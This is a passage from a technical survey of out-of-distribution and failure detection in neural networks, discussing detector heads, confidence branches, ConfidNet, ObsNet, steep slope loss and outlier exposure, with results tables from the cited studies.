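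More training doesn't help, because no example changes the second weight. If further steps give w = (10, 0) and b = −5, division by zero scores 0.993 and √−9 scores 0.007. The head is now more confident about both inputs, but it is still wrong about √−9.

In real backbones, different kinds of invalid input usually share some features. The table shows what the original head, with w = (6, 0) and b = −3, does when an unseen kind also changes the first feature.

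| Features of the unseen input | Weighted sum | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | 0.95 |
| (0.5, 1) | 0 | 0.50 |
| (0, 1) | −3 | 0.05 |
| (−0.5, 1) | −6 | 0.002 |

The more an unseen kind of input has in common with the seen kind, the higher it scores. This may explain why Kong and Ramanan's heads did much better on a trained network's features than on pixels, since those features are more likely to respond in the same way to different outliers. The last row may also explain Kong and Ramanan's reversed rankings, because an unseen input that differs from ordinary inputs in the opposite direction to the seen kind scores even lower than ordinary inputs do.

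Ordinary examples can make this worse. If the second feature means "square root" rather than "root of a negative number", valid problems such as √9 also activate it. Each one pushes the second weight below zero, because y is 0 and the change is −ηsx. The head then gives √−9 a lower score than the average ordinary problem.

The span argument holds exactly only for a linear head trained with plain gradient descent on a frozen backbone. Adam, a common alternative, scales the step for each weight separately, so the total change can leave the span. But it still can't learn a weight whose feature is zero in every training example. If training also updates the backbone, the features change, and a new kind of unanswerable input may end up closer to the seen kind or further from it.

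A similar problem affects models that learn to do arithmetic. Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026), in *Nothing from Something*, trained language models about the size of GPT-2 on 10,000 sums in which zero appeared only as the last digit of answers such as 10. None of the models could solve sums with zero as an operand or as the answer. When 64 of the training sums included zero, a model pretrained on ordinary English text solved over 60% of the test sums with zero. With 1,024 such training sums, it solved over 90%. Models without this pretraining needed about twice as many examples to do equally well.

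The researchers also left each of the other digits out of training in turn. The models handled missing digits in the middle of the range better than a missing 0 or 9. The researchers suggest that a model can fill in a missing 4 or 5 from its neighbours on both sides but has trouble extending beyond the digits it was trained on. This result is only an analogy for detector heads, since the models were solving sums and training updated all of their weights.

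### Easy cues in noise and text

Researchers have seen networks learn such shortcuts from artificial outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues distorted ordinary images with noise and trained a classifier to be uncertain about the results. They report that it quickly memorised the noise's statistical pattern and detected new out-of-distribution inputs no better than before, though they give no figures.

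In a similar experiment, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 while also teaching it to give all ten classes equal probability on noise images. They made half of these by shuffling the pixels of training images and half from random pixels, then blurred them all. In a second version, before training on each noise image, they changed its pixels by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, to make the classifier as confident as possible. The table shows AUROC with the highest softmax probability as the detector.

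| Test images | Normal training | Trained on noise | Trained on altered noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| New noise images | 0.827 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Altered noise images | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.999 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.850 | 0.978 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.856 | 0.850 | 0.852 |
| LSUN (classrooms) | 0.872 | 0.864 | 0.858 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.858 | 0.853 | 0.859 |

Training on noise made detection of new noise perfect but didn't improve detection on any of the last three sets. The network hadn't even learned a general rule for noise. In a worst-case test, the researchers searched for alterations to the noise that would fool the network. The altered images still look like noise to people, but the network was far more confident about them than about ordinary photographs. Training on altered noise fixed that weakness but still didn't help with the photographs.

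Training on noise still helped detect some unseen kinds of image. It greatly improved detection of house numbers, and with a classifier trained on SVHN instead, it improved detection on all four photographic test sets. Hein and colleagues observe that confidence is harder to reduce on images structured like the training images. Noise differs from photographs of cars and animals in obvious ways, so a network can learn to recognise it without learning how those photographs differ from pictures of classrooms.

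Text can contain equally easy cues. In the language experiments of Hendrycks and colleagues, detection improved significantly when they processed the outlier text to look more like the ordinary text, in one case by converting it to lower case and removing characters that never occurred in the ordinary data. They suggest that without such processing, the network may find cues that reveal which dataset a text comes from. For instance, if all the outliers and none of the ordinary texts contain capital letters, checking for capitals separates the two sets perfectly but misses any new outlier in lower case.

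### Features that the backbone has discarded

So far, the features have contained what the head needed. But a backbone learns to keep information that helps with its main task, which may not include the reason an input is invalid. Suppose the calculator's backbone has trained only on valid sums. The number under a square root was never negative, so the backbone could ignore a minus sign there without making errors. If it did, it would compute the same features for √−9 as for √9, and any head that reads only those features would give both the same score. Adding √−9 to the flagged examples wouldn't help. If both appear equally often in training, the best the head can do is score both 0.5.

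Becker and colleagues froze the ImageNet backbone they had trained with the penalty on memorisation, then trained a new head on its features with the same images and random labels. The new head predicted only 14.65% of the labels, compared with about 70% on a backbone trained without the penalty. These labels identify individual images and are unrelated to whether an input is valid, so the experiment shows only that training can remove information a head would need, or at least make it much harder to extract.

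Earlier blocks of the network may still contain some of that information. Penalising only the last of the 12 blocks reduced memorisation there but increased it in blocks 2 to 6. A detector that fails on the final features might therefore work on features from an earlier block.

When a head misses an unseen kind of input, the backbone may have discarded the cue, or the head may have failed to use it. Training a second head on that kind can help tell which. For example, Kong and Ramanan's head on ResNet-18 features detected street scenes well when trained on them, so its lower scores after training on other outliers were not due to missing features.

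### Confidence far from the training data

Hein and colleagues proved that a large class of networks becomes more certain as inputs get less like the training data. These are ReLU networks, which apply the function max(0, t) between layers. Such a network divides the space of all inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region, the score for every class is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

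As an input x is multiplied by a growing number α, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves, because there are finitely many regions and none has dents or holes. From then on, each class's score changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes tie for the fastest growth, one class's lead grows without limit and its softmax probability approaches 1. For example, if two classes have scores of 0.2α and 0.1α, the first has a probability of 0.52 at α = 1, 0.73 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 100. The theorem holds for almost every starting input, provided that no region gives two classes identical weights, a condition that normally trained networks are very unlikely to violate.

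A linear detector head behaves the same way. With w = (6, 0) and b = −3, an input at (−1, 0) scores 0.0001 and one at (−2, 0) scores 0.0000003. Both are unlike anything in the training set, yet the head rates the further one as more likely to be ordinary.

Dividing all the scores by a constant before the softmax, as ODIN does, only delays this, because the differences between them still grow without limit. Hein and colleagues add that a reject option doesn't help either. The score for an ordinary "none of these" class also changes at a constant rate, so it is highest only in directions where it happens to grow fastest.

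Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. The researchers scaled up random noise until their normally trained classifiers were 99.9% confident, then moved any out-of-range pixels back into the valid range. On each of four datasets, the classifiers were still more than 95% confident about at least 98.7% of the resulting images. After classifiers were trained on altered noise, that share fell to 3.4% for CIFAR-10 but only to 50.2% for SVHN. Many transformer backbones, including ViT-B/16, also rescale their features to a standard size in a final step. A linear head on such a backbone never receives arbitrarily large features, but it can still be confidently wrong about the features it does receive.

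Other designs avoid high confidence far from the training data. Hein and colleagues show that in a radial basis function network, where each unit's response fades with distance from a training example, all classes become almost equally likely far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) keeps the ReLU network but adds an extra class whose score is guaranteed to exceed the others far from the data. Neither guarantee helps with invalid inputs that are close to valid ones, such as √−9 when the training set contains √9.

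## What happens when the training examples are the model's own mistakes?

A head can learn from the main model's own mistakes, so developers don't have to collect flagged examples separately. They run the model on data with known answers and mark each output as correct or wrong. If the calculator outputs 13 for 84 ÷ 7, that problem becomes a flagged example. But an accurate model makes few mistakes, and the ordinary inputs it gets wrong may look nothing like an unseen kind of invalid input.

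*Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) calls this task failure prediction and limits it to in-distribution inputs. A head can do well on it without receiving an input from a new source or one with no right answer.

### Few mistakes, and perhaps unusual ones

Suppose a classifier is 99% accurate on its 50,000 training images. It makes only 500 errors, so a head that outputs "correct" for every image is also 99% accurate. Training puts little pressure on the head to improve, because giving every image a 1% chance of being an error already brings the average loss down to 0.056, compared with 0.693 for a head that always outputs 50%.

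The 500 errors may also differ from the errors the classifier will make on new images. A network can memorise training images that it would otherwise have got wrong, so the remaining errors are on images it failed to memorise, perhaps because the label is wrong or the picture is unreadable. On new data, the network also fails on clear pictures that differ from its training images, and the head may have few examples of these failures.

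Developers can avoid this problem by collecting errors on held-out images, but then they have even fewer errors. If they hold out 5,000 of the 50,000 images and the classifier is 97% accurate on them, they get 150 errors, and the classifier trains on a tenth less data.

### The confidence branch

The confidence branch of DeVries and Taylor learns from mistakes while the main model is still training. They compare it to a student who can ask for hints in a test but loses a few marks for each one. For every training example, the method takes four steps:

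1. The network outputs its class probabilities p, and the branch outputs a confidence c between 0 and 1.
2. The training procedure mixes in the right answer y, which is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. The new prediction is p′ = c·p + (1 − c)·y.
3. The task loss is −log of the probability that p′ gives to the right class.
4. A penalty of −λ log c is added to the loss, where λ sets the price of a hint.

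Without the penalty, the network could reach zero loss by always setting c to 0 and copying the answer. The table shows the total loss with λ = 0.5 for two examples, where the network gives the right class a probability of 0.1 in one and 0.9 in the other.

| Confidence c | Loss when the right class has 0.1 | Loss when the right class has 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
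| 0.1 | 1.25 | 1.16 |

A hint lowers the total loss only when the network's own answer is bad. If r is the network's probability for the right class, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives the best confidence, c = λ / ((1 + λ)(1 − r)), capped at 1. With λ = 0.5, c is 0.37 for r = 0.1, 0.67 for r = 0.5, and 1 for any r above two thirds. The branch therefore learns to estimate, roughly, whether the network gives the right class enough probability. After training, the network gets no hints, and developers flag an input when c is low.

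DeVries and Taylor had to adjust the method to make this work. As the network improved, c drifted to 1 for every input, so they set a target for the average of −log c, raising λ when the average was above the target and lowering λ when it was below. The network could also rely on hints instead of learning difficult examples, so they gave hints on only half of each batch.

The third adjustment is meant to keep the network making some mistakes during training. Large networks often learned to classify every image in a small training set correctly, and the branch then began to give low confidence to easy images. The target may be partly responsible, since λ keeps falling until some examples receive low confidence, even if the network classifies them all correctly. DeVries and Taylor therefore cropped and flipped the images at random and used Cutout, which masks a random patch of each image. They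 suggest that stopping training early may also help. The altered images are harder to classify, but they don't include any new kinds of image.

The branch still helped on kinds of outliers it had not seen. DeVries and Taylor trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 without any outliers, then tested them on photographs from TinyImageNet and two collections of scenes. For VGG13, AUROC was 0.971 with the branch and 0.939 with the highest softmax probability of a network trained without it. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images, the branch reduced the share of outliers accepted from 41.6% to 19.2%. The improvement was smaller for DenseNet, whose AUROC rose from 0.941 to 0.953.

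Mistakes can also help set the threshold. DeVries and Taylor compared a threshold chosen with real outliers to one chosen with misclassified held-out images, and averaged the error rates on ordinary images and outliers. Using misclassified images instead of outliers raised the average error from 9.1% to 10.8% for VGG13 and from 10.9% to 12.7% for DenseNet. With thresholds chosen from mistakes, DenseNet's plain softmax score had an average error of 11.8%, lower than the branch's. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) still describes the branch's output as a score for both failures and OOD inputs.

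### Predicting the true-class probability

A confidence branch changes how the main model trains. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, instead froze a finished classifier and attached a five-layer head called ConfidNet to the features that feed its final layer. ConfidNet learns to predict the true-class probability, the probability that the classifier gives to the right class.

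If the true-class probability is above 1/2, the classifier must be right, because no other class can have more. If there are K classes and it is below 1/K, the classifier must be wrong, because the highest of K probabilities is at least 1/K. Between these limits, the prediction can be right or wrong. For example, a classifier that gives three classes 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 is right if the first is the true class, while one that gives them 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05 is wrong if the second is the true class. The true-class probability is 0.40 in both cases. Corbière and colleagues found that such overlaps between correct and wrong predictions were very rare in practice.

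The right class of a new input is unknown, so ConfidNet estimates the true-class probability from the features. It trains on the squared difference between its estimate and the true value. A label of "correct" treats a prediction made with probability 0.51 the same as one made with 0.999, whereas the true-class probability distinguishes them. The head can therefore learn from the 49,500 correct predictions in the earlier example which images the model only barely got right.

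The researchers measured AUPR-Error, the area under the precision–recall curve for detecting errors. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are errors, and recall is the share of errors that are flagged. On CIFAR-10, ConfidNet scored 49.9%, compared with 48.0% for the same head trained on "correct" and "wrong" labels and 45.4% for the highest softmax probability. Across six combinations of dataset and model, ConfidNet's AUROC was only 0.002 to 0.007 higher than that of the highest softmax probability.

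Corbière and colleagues also trained ConfidNet on a held-out tenth of the data instead of the classifier's own training images. AUPR-Error fell in five of the six combinations, with the largest drop, from 57.3% to 33.4%, for a small network on MNIST. The exception was CIFAR-100, where it rose from 73.7% to 73.9%. The CIFAR-100 classifier was 95.56% accurate on its training images but only 65.96% accurate on held-out ones. The 5,000 held-out images therefore included about 1,700 errors, not far below the roughly 2,000 in the other 45,000 training images. Held-out errors seem to be at least as useful as training errors when there are enough of them, but an accurate classifier rarely makes enough errors on a held-out set.

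In *Failure Prediction by Confidence Estimation of Uncertainty-Aware Dirichlet Networks*, Tsiligkaridis (2020) adjusted the training criterion for the imbalance between correct predictions and failures, and reported better results than ConfidNet's approach on several image tasks. But a head can't learn a true-class probability for an unanswerable input such as 84 ÷ 0, because the input has no right class. Corbière and colleagues tested ConfidNet only on errors from the dataset it had trained on.

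### Making the model fail on purpose

Besnier, Bursuc and colleagues (*Triggering Failures*, 2021) dealt with the shortage by creating new mistakes. Their main model is a segmentation network, which assigns a class such as "road" or "car" to every pixel of a street scene. If the scene contains a cow and the network has no class for cows, it mislabels every pixel of the cow. A head that predicts mistakes could therefore also detect unknown objects.

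The researchers create mistakes by selecting a randomly shaped region in a training image and shifting each pixel in it very slightly in the direction that most increases the main network's loss. This is called an adversarial attack. The main network, which is frozen, then mislabels many of those pixels, and a second network, ObsNet, learns to predict where the main network is wrong. ObsNet is about as large as the main network and takes the image, the main network's output and its intermediate features as input. Besnier and colleagues reason that attacked regions lie just outside the known classes, as unknown objects would, and that a local shape may resemble an object.

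They tested ObsNet on 233 street scenes, each with an animal pasted into it. The supplement to *Triggering Failures* (2021) compares different versions.

| Version of ObsNet | Attack used in training | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Full | None | 0.891 |
| Full | Scattered pixels | 0.892 |
| Full | Whole image | 0.895 |
| Full | Random shape | 0.909 |
| Smaller network, similar to ConfidNet | None | 0.853 |
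| Without intermediate features | None | 0.744 |

Attacks on random shapes raised AUROC by 0.018, while attacks on the whole image or on scattered pixels barely helped. Removing the intermediate features from ObsNet's inputs had a much larger effect, lowering AUROC by 0.147. This fits the earlier finding that a network's later layers can lose information that its earlier layers still contain.

The pasted animals may also make the attacks look more useful than they are, because both the animals and the attacked regions have sharp edges that don't belong in the scene. In *Learning to Generate Training Datasets for Robust Semantic Segmentation* (2023), the attacks raised ObsNet's AUROC by only 0.004 on StreetHazards, a set of synthetic street scenes with 250 unseen object classes, and by 0.005 on BDD Anomaly.

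Besnier and colleagues also tested ConfidNet on BDD Anomaly with a more accurate segmentation network. ConfidNet's AUROC was 0.809, slightly worse than the softmax score's 0.814, while ObsNet with attacks reached 0.830. They attribute ConfidNet's result to having fewer errors to learn from. If so, improving the main model can make its error detector worse.

Attacks can supply any number of mistakes, but an attacked picture of a car still shows a car, so it has a right answer that the network misses. In the calculator's case, such attacks would produce more valid sums that it gets wrong, but no divisions by zero.

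### Changing the loss

Luo, Wong and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Predict Trustworthiness with Steep Slope Loss*, kept the existing mistakes but changed how much weight they get in training. They trained heads on ImageNet's training images to predict whether a classifier was right. Each head was a linear layer on a copy of an image backbone, and training updated both. The table gives results for the ViT-B/16 classifier, which was 83.9% accurate on 50,000 new images. Focal loss is a variant of the usual loss that gives more weight to examples the head predicts poorly.

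| Loss | Correct predictions accepted | Errors caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual loss (cross-entropy) | 99.99% | 0.02% | 0.516 |
| Focal loss | 99.15% | 1.35% | 0.524 |
| True-class probability | 99.73% | 0.00% | 0.601 |
| Steep slope loss | 87.52% | 38.27% | 0.737 |

Trained with the usual loss, the head caught about two of the classifier's 8,050 errors. It had learned to accept everything, as in the example with 500 errors.

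The steep slope loss depends on m, the distance between an example's features and the head's boundary. This distance is positive if the example is on the right side and negative if it is on the wrong side. The loss is

exp(−α m / (1 + |m|)) − exp(−α),

which is close to zero far on the right side and levels off at a maximum far on the wrong side. For this backbone, the researchers set α to 1 for correct predictions and 3 for errors. Rejecting a correct prediction then costs at most 2.35, while accepting an error costs up to 20.0. Simply giving errors more weight in the usual loss didn't work as well.

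The new head caught about 3,080 errors but also rejected about 5,240 correct predictions. It judged 79.6% of predictions correctly. A head that accepts everything would score higher, at 83.9%, but would be far less useful because it catches no errors.

These results probably exaggerate the weakness of the other losses. Luo and colleagues trained each head for only one pass through the data, and they don't report the plain softmax score on ImageNet. They also count the true-class-probability head as catching an error only if the head's output is below 1/1,000, so its 0.00% is weak evidence of how well it ranks predictions. On CIFAR-10, that head's AUROC of 0.921 nearly matched the steep slope loss's 0.922. On MNIST, the steep slope head had an AUROC of 0.988 but caught no errors at its default threshold.

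Luo and colleagues then tested the ImageNet heads on images from new sources. AUROC with the steep slope loss fell from 0.737 to 0.677 on images redrawn in other artistic styles, to 0.654 on images altered by an attack, and to between 0.643 and 0.709 on four kinds of blur. The threshold transferred less well than the ranking. On the restyled images, the head caught 81% of errors but accepted only 44% of correct predictions. It caught only 24% of errors on the attacked images. All of these images belonged to ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the test doesn't show how the head would handle an input with no correct class.

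### A model with plenty of mistakes

*Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) studies a detector that had many errors to learn from. The paper's main model, LLaMA-2-7B-chat, is an old and fairly weak language model that got 72% of the test questions wrong. The questions come from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The detector learned from 2,568 written solutions, each labeled by whether its final answer was right. It reads the solution's text, whereas a probe reads the model's activations.

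It checks whether the stated equations are true and whether the solution uses the numbers in the question, computes the quantity asked for, and uses only known values in each step. It also uses word frequencies. Its AUROC on 1,319 new questions was 0.741.

But the detector flagged only 12% of solutions with a wrong plan, compared with 18.3% of correct solutions. In one question, ducks lay 16 eggs a day, their owner eats three and bakes with four, and she sells the rest for $2 each. The right answer is $18. The model multiplied 16 by 3, subtracted 3 and then 4, and doubled the result to get $82. Every equation is true, every number comes from the question or an earlier step, and the answer is an amount of money, so the detector did not flag it.

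A lack of examples doesn't explain this, because wrong plans were the largest of eight groups of failures in the training questions, with 254 of the 1,068 failed first attempts. The detector did much better on solutions that set up algebra without solving it, although there were only 94 of those. Hegde concludes that a wrong plan carried out correctly leaves no trace in the signals the detector reads. Such a solution contains true equations and familiar numbers, as correct solutions do, so more examples would give the detector little to learn from. Chance may account for part of the difference between 12% and 18.3%, since the test had only 180 wrong-plan failures with a usable result, but the detector clearly wasn't picking them out.

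The detector's signals lack a cue that is present in the input. Anyone who reads the question can see that multiplying the eggs laid by the eggs eaten makes no sense. Hegde also tried a check that adds new evidence by changing one number in the question, recalculating the solution's equations with that number, and comparing the result with the model's answer to the changed question. The two disagreed for 140 of the 180 wrong plans (78%) and for 45.5% of correct solutions. The check raises many false alarms, but it flags wrong plans more often than correct solutions, which supports the missing-cue explanation. The evidence is indirect because Hegde didn't retrain the detector with more wrong-plan examples, and it comes from one model and one dataset.

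Catching more errors would not have helped this model much. When the detector flagged an answer, the model tried the question again, and its new answer replaced the old one. Of the flagged answers, this corrected 58 of the 473 that were wrong but made 50 of the 67 correct ones wrong, a net gain of eight questions out of 1,319. Hegde estimates that even a perfect detector with the same number of retries would have gained only about 66.

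## How does outlier exposure work, and how far does it carry over?

Outlier exposure trains a classifier to make low-confidence predictions on a large, varied set of inputs from outside its task, in the hope that it will do the same on outliers it never trained on. These training inputs come from sources such as photographs collected from the web, unlike a model's own mistakes, which all come from ordinary data. On small images, the method has greatly improved detection of many kinds of outliers not seen in training. It has helped far less with some new inputs that closely resemble ordinary ones, and on a later benchmark with larger images it was barely better than the plain softmax score.

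### The training objective

Hendrycks and colleagues introduced the method in 2018 by adding one term to the usual classification loss. For a classifier with K classes, training minimises

(average over ordinary inputs x of −log p_y(x)) + λ × (average over outliers x′ of −[log p₁(x′) + … + log p_K(x′)] / K).

Here p_k is the probability the classifier gives to class k, y is the correct class of an ordinary input, and λ is the weight of the new term. That term is the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution, which gives each of the K classes probability 1/K, to the classifier's output. It reaches its minimum, log K, when the output is also uniform.

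Suppose we train a classifier of cats, dogs and horses with a picture of an aeroplane as an outlier. The table shows the new term, before multiplying by λ, for four possible outputs.

| Probabilities for cat, dog, horse | Highest probability | Cross-entropy from uniform |
|---|---|---|
| 0.936, 0.047, 0.017 | 0.94 | 2.40 |
| 0.490, 0.490, 0.020 | 0.49 | 1.78 |
| 0.507, 0.307, 0.186 | 0.51 | 1.18 |
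| 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.33 | 1.10 |

In the top row, the three negative logarithms are 0.07, 3.06 and 4.07, which average 2.40. Gradient descent changes each class's score in proportion to 1/3 minus its probability, so it lowers the score for cat and raises the other two. These changes shrink to zero as the output becomes uniform. The term penalises a very low probability for any class as well as a very high one, so an output of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 gets a larger penalty than one of 0.507, 0.307 and 0.186, even though its highest probability is slightly lower.

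The two parts of the loss conflict if the backbone computes the same features for the aeroplane and a photograph of a cat. If both images appear equally often and λ is 0.5, the loss is lowest when the classifier gives both a probability of 0.78 for cat and 0.11 for each of the other classes. It can't flag the aeroplane without flagging the cat, and its confidence on the cat has dropped. The loss can fall further only if the backbone learns features that separate the two images.

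For this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network instead of training a separate binary head on a frozen backbone. Outlier exposure adds no module or output. Developers flag an input when the classifier's highest class probability is low, as they would without the extra training.

### The 2018 results

Hendrycks and colleagues started from trained classifiers and fine-tuned most of the image ones for ten passes through the ordinary data. They took outliers for the classifiers of very small images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection from the web. For TinyImageNet and Places365, a dataset of scenes, they used outliers from ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 classes. They removed outlier images that also appeared in the CIFAR datasets or in ImageNet's standard 1,000 classes, so that the training outliers would not include test outliers.

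They fixed λ at 0.5 for images and 1 for text. They chose these values without the test outliers, using separate validation outliers such as random noise and ordinary pictures cut into 16 squares and shuffled. The table gives averages over eight or nine test sets, with the highest softmax probability as the detector.

| Ordinary images | FPR95 before | FPR95 after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
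| SVHN | 6.3% | 0.1% | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% | 0.893 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% | 0.731 | 0.879 |
| TinyImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% | 0.649 | 0.922 |
| Places365 | 63.5% | 28.2% | 0.665 | 0.906 |

When set to catch 95% of outliers, the CIFAR-10 classifier wrongly flagged about a third of ordinary images before fine-tuning with outliers and less than a tenth afterward. Its classification error barely changed, from 5.16% to 5.27%. Training with outliers from the start took longer but worked even better, with a classification error of 4.26% and 6.15% of ordinary images wrongly flagged. The method also helped three text classifiers. For one that sorts questions by topic, the share of ordinary questions wrongly flagged at the setting that catches 90% of outliers fell from 43.5% to 0.8%.

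Some of the test outliers looked nothing like the training ones. A classifier of house numbers, fine-tuned on web photographs, improved from 0.964 to 0.998 on icons and emojis. But many other test outliers may have resembled training images. A huge web collection presumably contains plenty of landscapes, rooms and patterned surfaces, even after the CIFAR images are removed. The classifier may therefore have trained on pictures similar to the Places365 scenes it later detects, even though that dataset is new to it. The researchers found that the variety of the training outliers mattered as well as their number, which fits this explanation.

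The reported results do not include detection on held-out images from the auxiliary collection, so they cannot be used to calculate a generalisation gap. The results also differ widely between test sets, which the averages do not show.

| Ordinary images | Test outliers | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 0.647 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.714 | 0.869 |
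| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.754 | 0.757 |
| Places365 | ImageNet | 0.630 | 0.865 |
| Places365 | Places69 (69 other types of scene) | 0.615 | 0.631 |

With CIFAR-100 as the ordinary data, outlier exposure barely helped detect images from CIFAR-10 or Places69, the test sets most like CIFAR-100. CIFAR-10's trucks, for instance, resemble CIFAR-100's pickup trucks. Similarity can't be the whole explanation, because outlier exposure raised AUROC from 0.879 to 0.933 when CIFAR-10 was the ordinary data and CIFAR-100 the outliers.

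This weakness matters for unanswerable inputs because they often differ from valid ones in one small detail. A calculator trained to reject random strings of text might learn to reject other nonsense, but it might still miss √−9, which differs from √9 by a single character.

Choosing harder outliers may help. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) compared several outlier sets for CIFAR-100 and concluded that ones close to the ordinary classes are useful for training. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave difficult outliers more weight, detection improved on the hardest test sets but became slightly worse on noise. Training on outliers close to ordinary data therefore doesn't automatically teach a network to reject distant ones.

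### Adding outliers to a detector head

The experiment closest to a detector head used DeVries and Taylor's confidence branch, which normally learns from ordinary data alone. For each outlier, Hendrycks and colleagues added 0.5 × log c to the network's loss, where c is the branch's confidence. Log c falls as c falls, so training pushes the confidence on outliers towards zero. The table gives FPR95.

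| Ordinary images | Softmax score | Confidence branch | Branch with outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 49.3% | 38.7% | 20.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.6% | 47.9% | 42.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 64.3% | 66.9% | 20.1% |

On TinyImageNet, the branch was slightly worse than the softmax score until it trained on outliers. Its FPR95 then fell from 66.9% to 20.1%, and its AUROC rose from 0.634 to 0.906. The branch's design stayed the same, so the improvement supports the idea that it had lacked suitable, varied examples. But the outliers also trained the rest of the network, so the experiment doesn't show how much a head on a frozen backbone would gain.

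It also doesn't show that a dedicated branch is worth having. In the main experiment, the plain softmax score with outlier exposure had a lower FPR95 than the networks with a branch on all three datasets, at 9.5%, 38.5% and 14.0%. The comparison is rough because the networks with a branch were wider and trained differently.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried a "reject class", an extra output for outliers. Outlier exposure improved it, but it still performed worse than using the confidence of an ordinary multiclass classifier. They give no figures for this comparison. One possible reason is that a reject class requires the network to group very different outliers together, whereas a uniform output only requires it to find no good evidence for any known class. This doesn't contradict the result from Kong and Ramanan, who compared an extra class with a separate binary head.

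*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of detectors for plant diseases, treats an explicit outlier class as a rough upper bound on performance when developers know the outliers in advance and can label them. Adding the class disrupts the features of an already fine-tuned classifier, so the researchers restarted training from general ImageNet weights. Outlier exposure is easier to add to a finished model because it leaves the classifier's set of outputs unchanged.

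### A stricter benchmark

The 2018 figures are now mainly of historical interest. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2024), in *Margin-bounded Confidence Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, note that 80 Million Tiny Images is no longer used because it contains biased and offensive images. They used a cleaned subset of 300,000 images instead. They found that after outlier exposure, a CIFAR-100 classifier's confidence on outliers still overlapped noticeably with its confidence on ordinary images, with some outliers scoring higher than ordinary images. To address this, they add a penalty that depends on the difference in confidence between the two groups.

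*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compares about 40 methods under common rules. It uses separate classes for training, validation and test outliers, and divides the test sets into near-OOD, which are harder to detect, and far-OOD. For the CIFAR datasets, the near group contains pictures of other objects, and the far group contains digits, textures and scenes. The table gives AUROC for the softmax score without and with outlier exposure, averaged over three training runs.

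| Ordinary images | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.880 → 0.948 | 0.907 → 0.960 | 95.1% → 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.803 → 0.883 | 0.778 → 0.814 | 77.3% → 76.8% |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.833 → 0.848 | 0.901 → 0.890 | 86.4% → 85.8% |

Outlier exposure clearly helped on both CIFAR datasets. On ImageNet-200, which contains 200 of ImageNet's classes, it slightly improved near-OOD detection and slightly worsened far-OOD detection. It reached 0.848 on near-OOD, compared with 0.837 for the best method that only adds a new score to a finished classifier. On far-OOD, however, one of those methods, ASH, reached 0.939. ASH prunes and rescales a trained network's activations. It doesn't train on outliers, but the benchmark uses validation outliers to tune such methods' settings.

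The source of the outliers may partly explain the difference. For ImageNet-200, they came from ImageNet's other 800 classes, so ordinary images and outliers had the same source and the network had to tell them apart by content. For the CIFAR datasets, the ordinary images came from Tiny Images and the outliers from TIN-597, a set of 597 ImageNet classes, so a network could reduce its loss by learning how shrunken ImageNet photographs look. TinyImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets, contains new classes but comes from the same source as those outliers.

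An average over two test sets can hide such an effect. For CIFAR-100, the near-OOD test sets are TinyImageNet and CIFAR-10, and outlier exposure hardly helped on CIFAR-10 in 2018. The average of 0.883 could, for example, come from 0.77 on CIFAR-10 and 0.996 on TinyImageNet. Other explanations are possible, since ImageNet-200 has larger images than the CIFAR datasets.

### The 2025 objections

Li and colleagues argue that outlier exposure doesn't fix the basic problem with using a classifier as a detector. The classifier still chooses only among the known classes, so its uncertainty is about which of them fits, not whether any does. Training can make that uncertainty high on the auxiliary outliers, but the features that separate ordinary images from one set of outliers often don't separate them from another.

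Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with and without TIN-597 as outliers. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of six datasets with new classes, but not on MNIST. They suggest that this is because handwritten digits differ so much from natural photographs. That difference alone can't explain the result, since outlier exposure worked earlier with emojis, but that classifier's ordinary data were house numbers and its outliers came from a far broader collection. The MNIST result shows at least that 597 classes of photographs don't reliably prepare a network for a very different kind of image.

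Their other objection concerns images the classifier should answer. They measured accuracy on three sets of shifted images of known classes. STL-10 and CINIC-10 contain pictures from other sources, while CIFAR-10-C contains CIFAR-10 pictures with effects such as fog, blur and noise. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy by more than 10% across these sets. A network that has learned to be uncertain about almost everything unlike its training data may also be uncertain about a foggy picture of a ship.

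Lower confidence alone doesn't reduce accuracy, which depends only on which class has the highest probability. The training must also have changed which class that is for some images. Part of the loss may come from the choice of outliers, since STL-10 and much of CINIC-10 come from ImageNet, as TIN-597 does. A network that learned to give uniform outputs for shrunken ImageNet photographs would do badly on ImageNet's cats and ships too. The shared source can't explain the loss on CIFAR-10-C, whose images come from CIFAR-10 itself.

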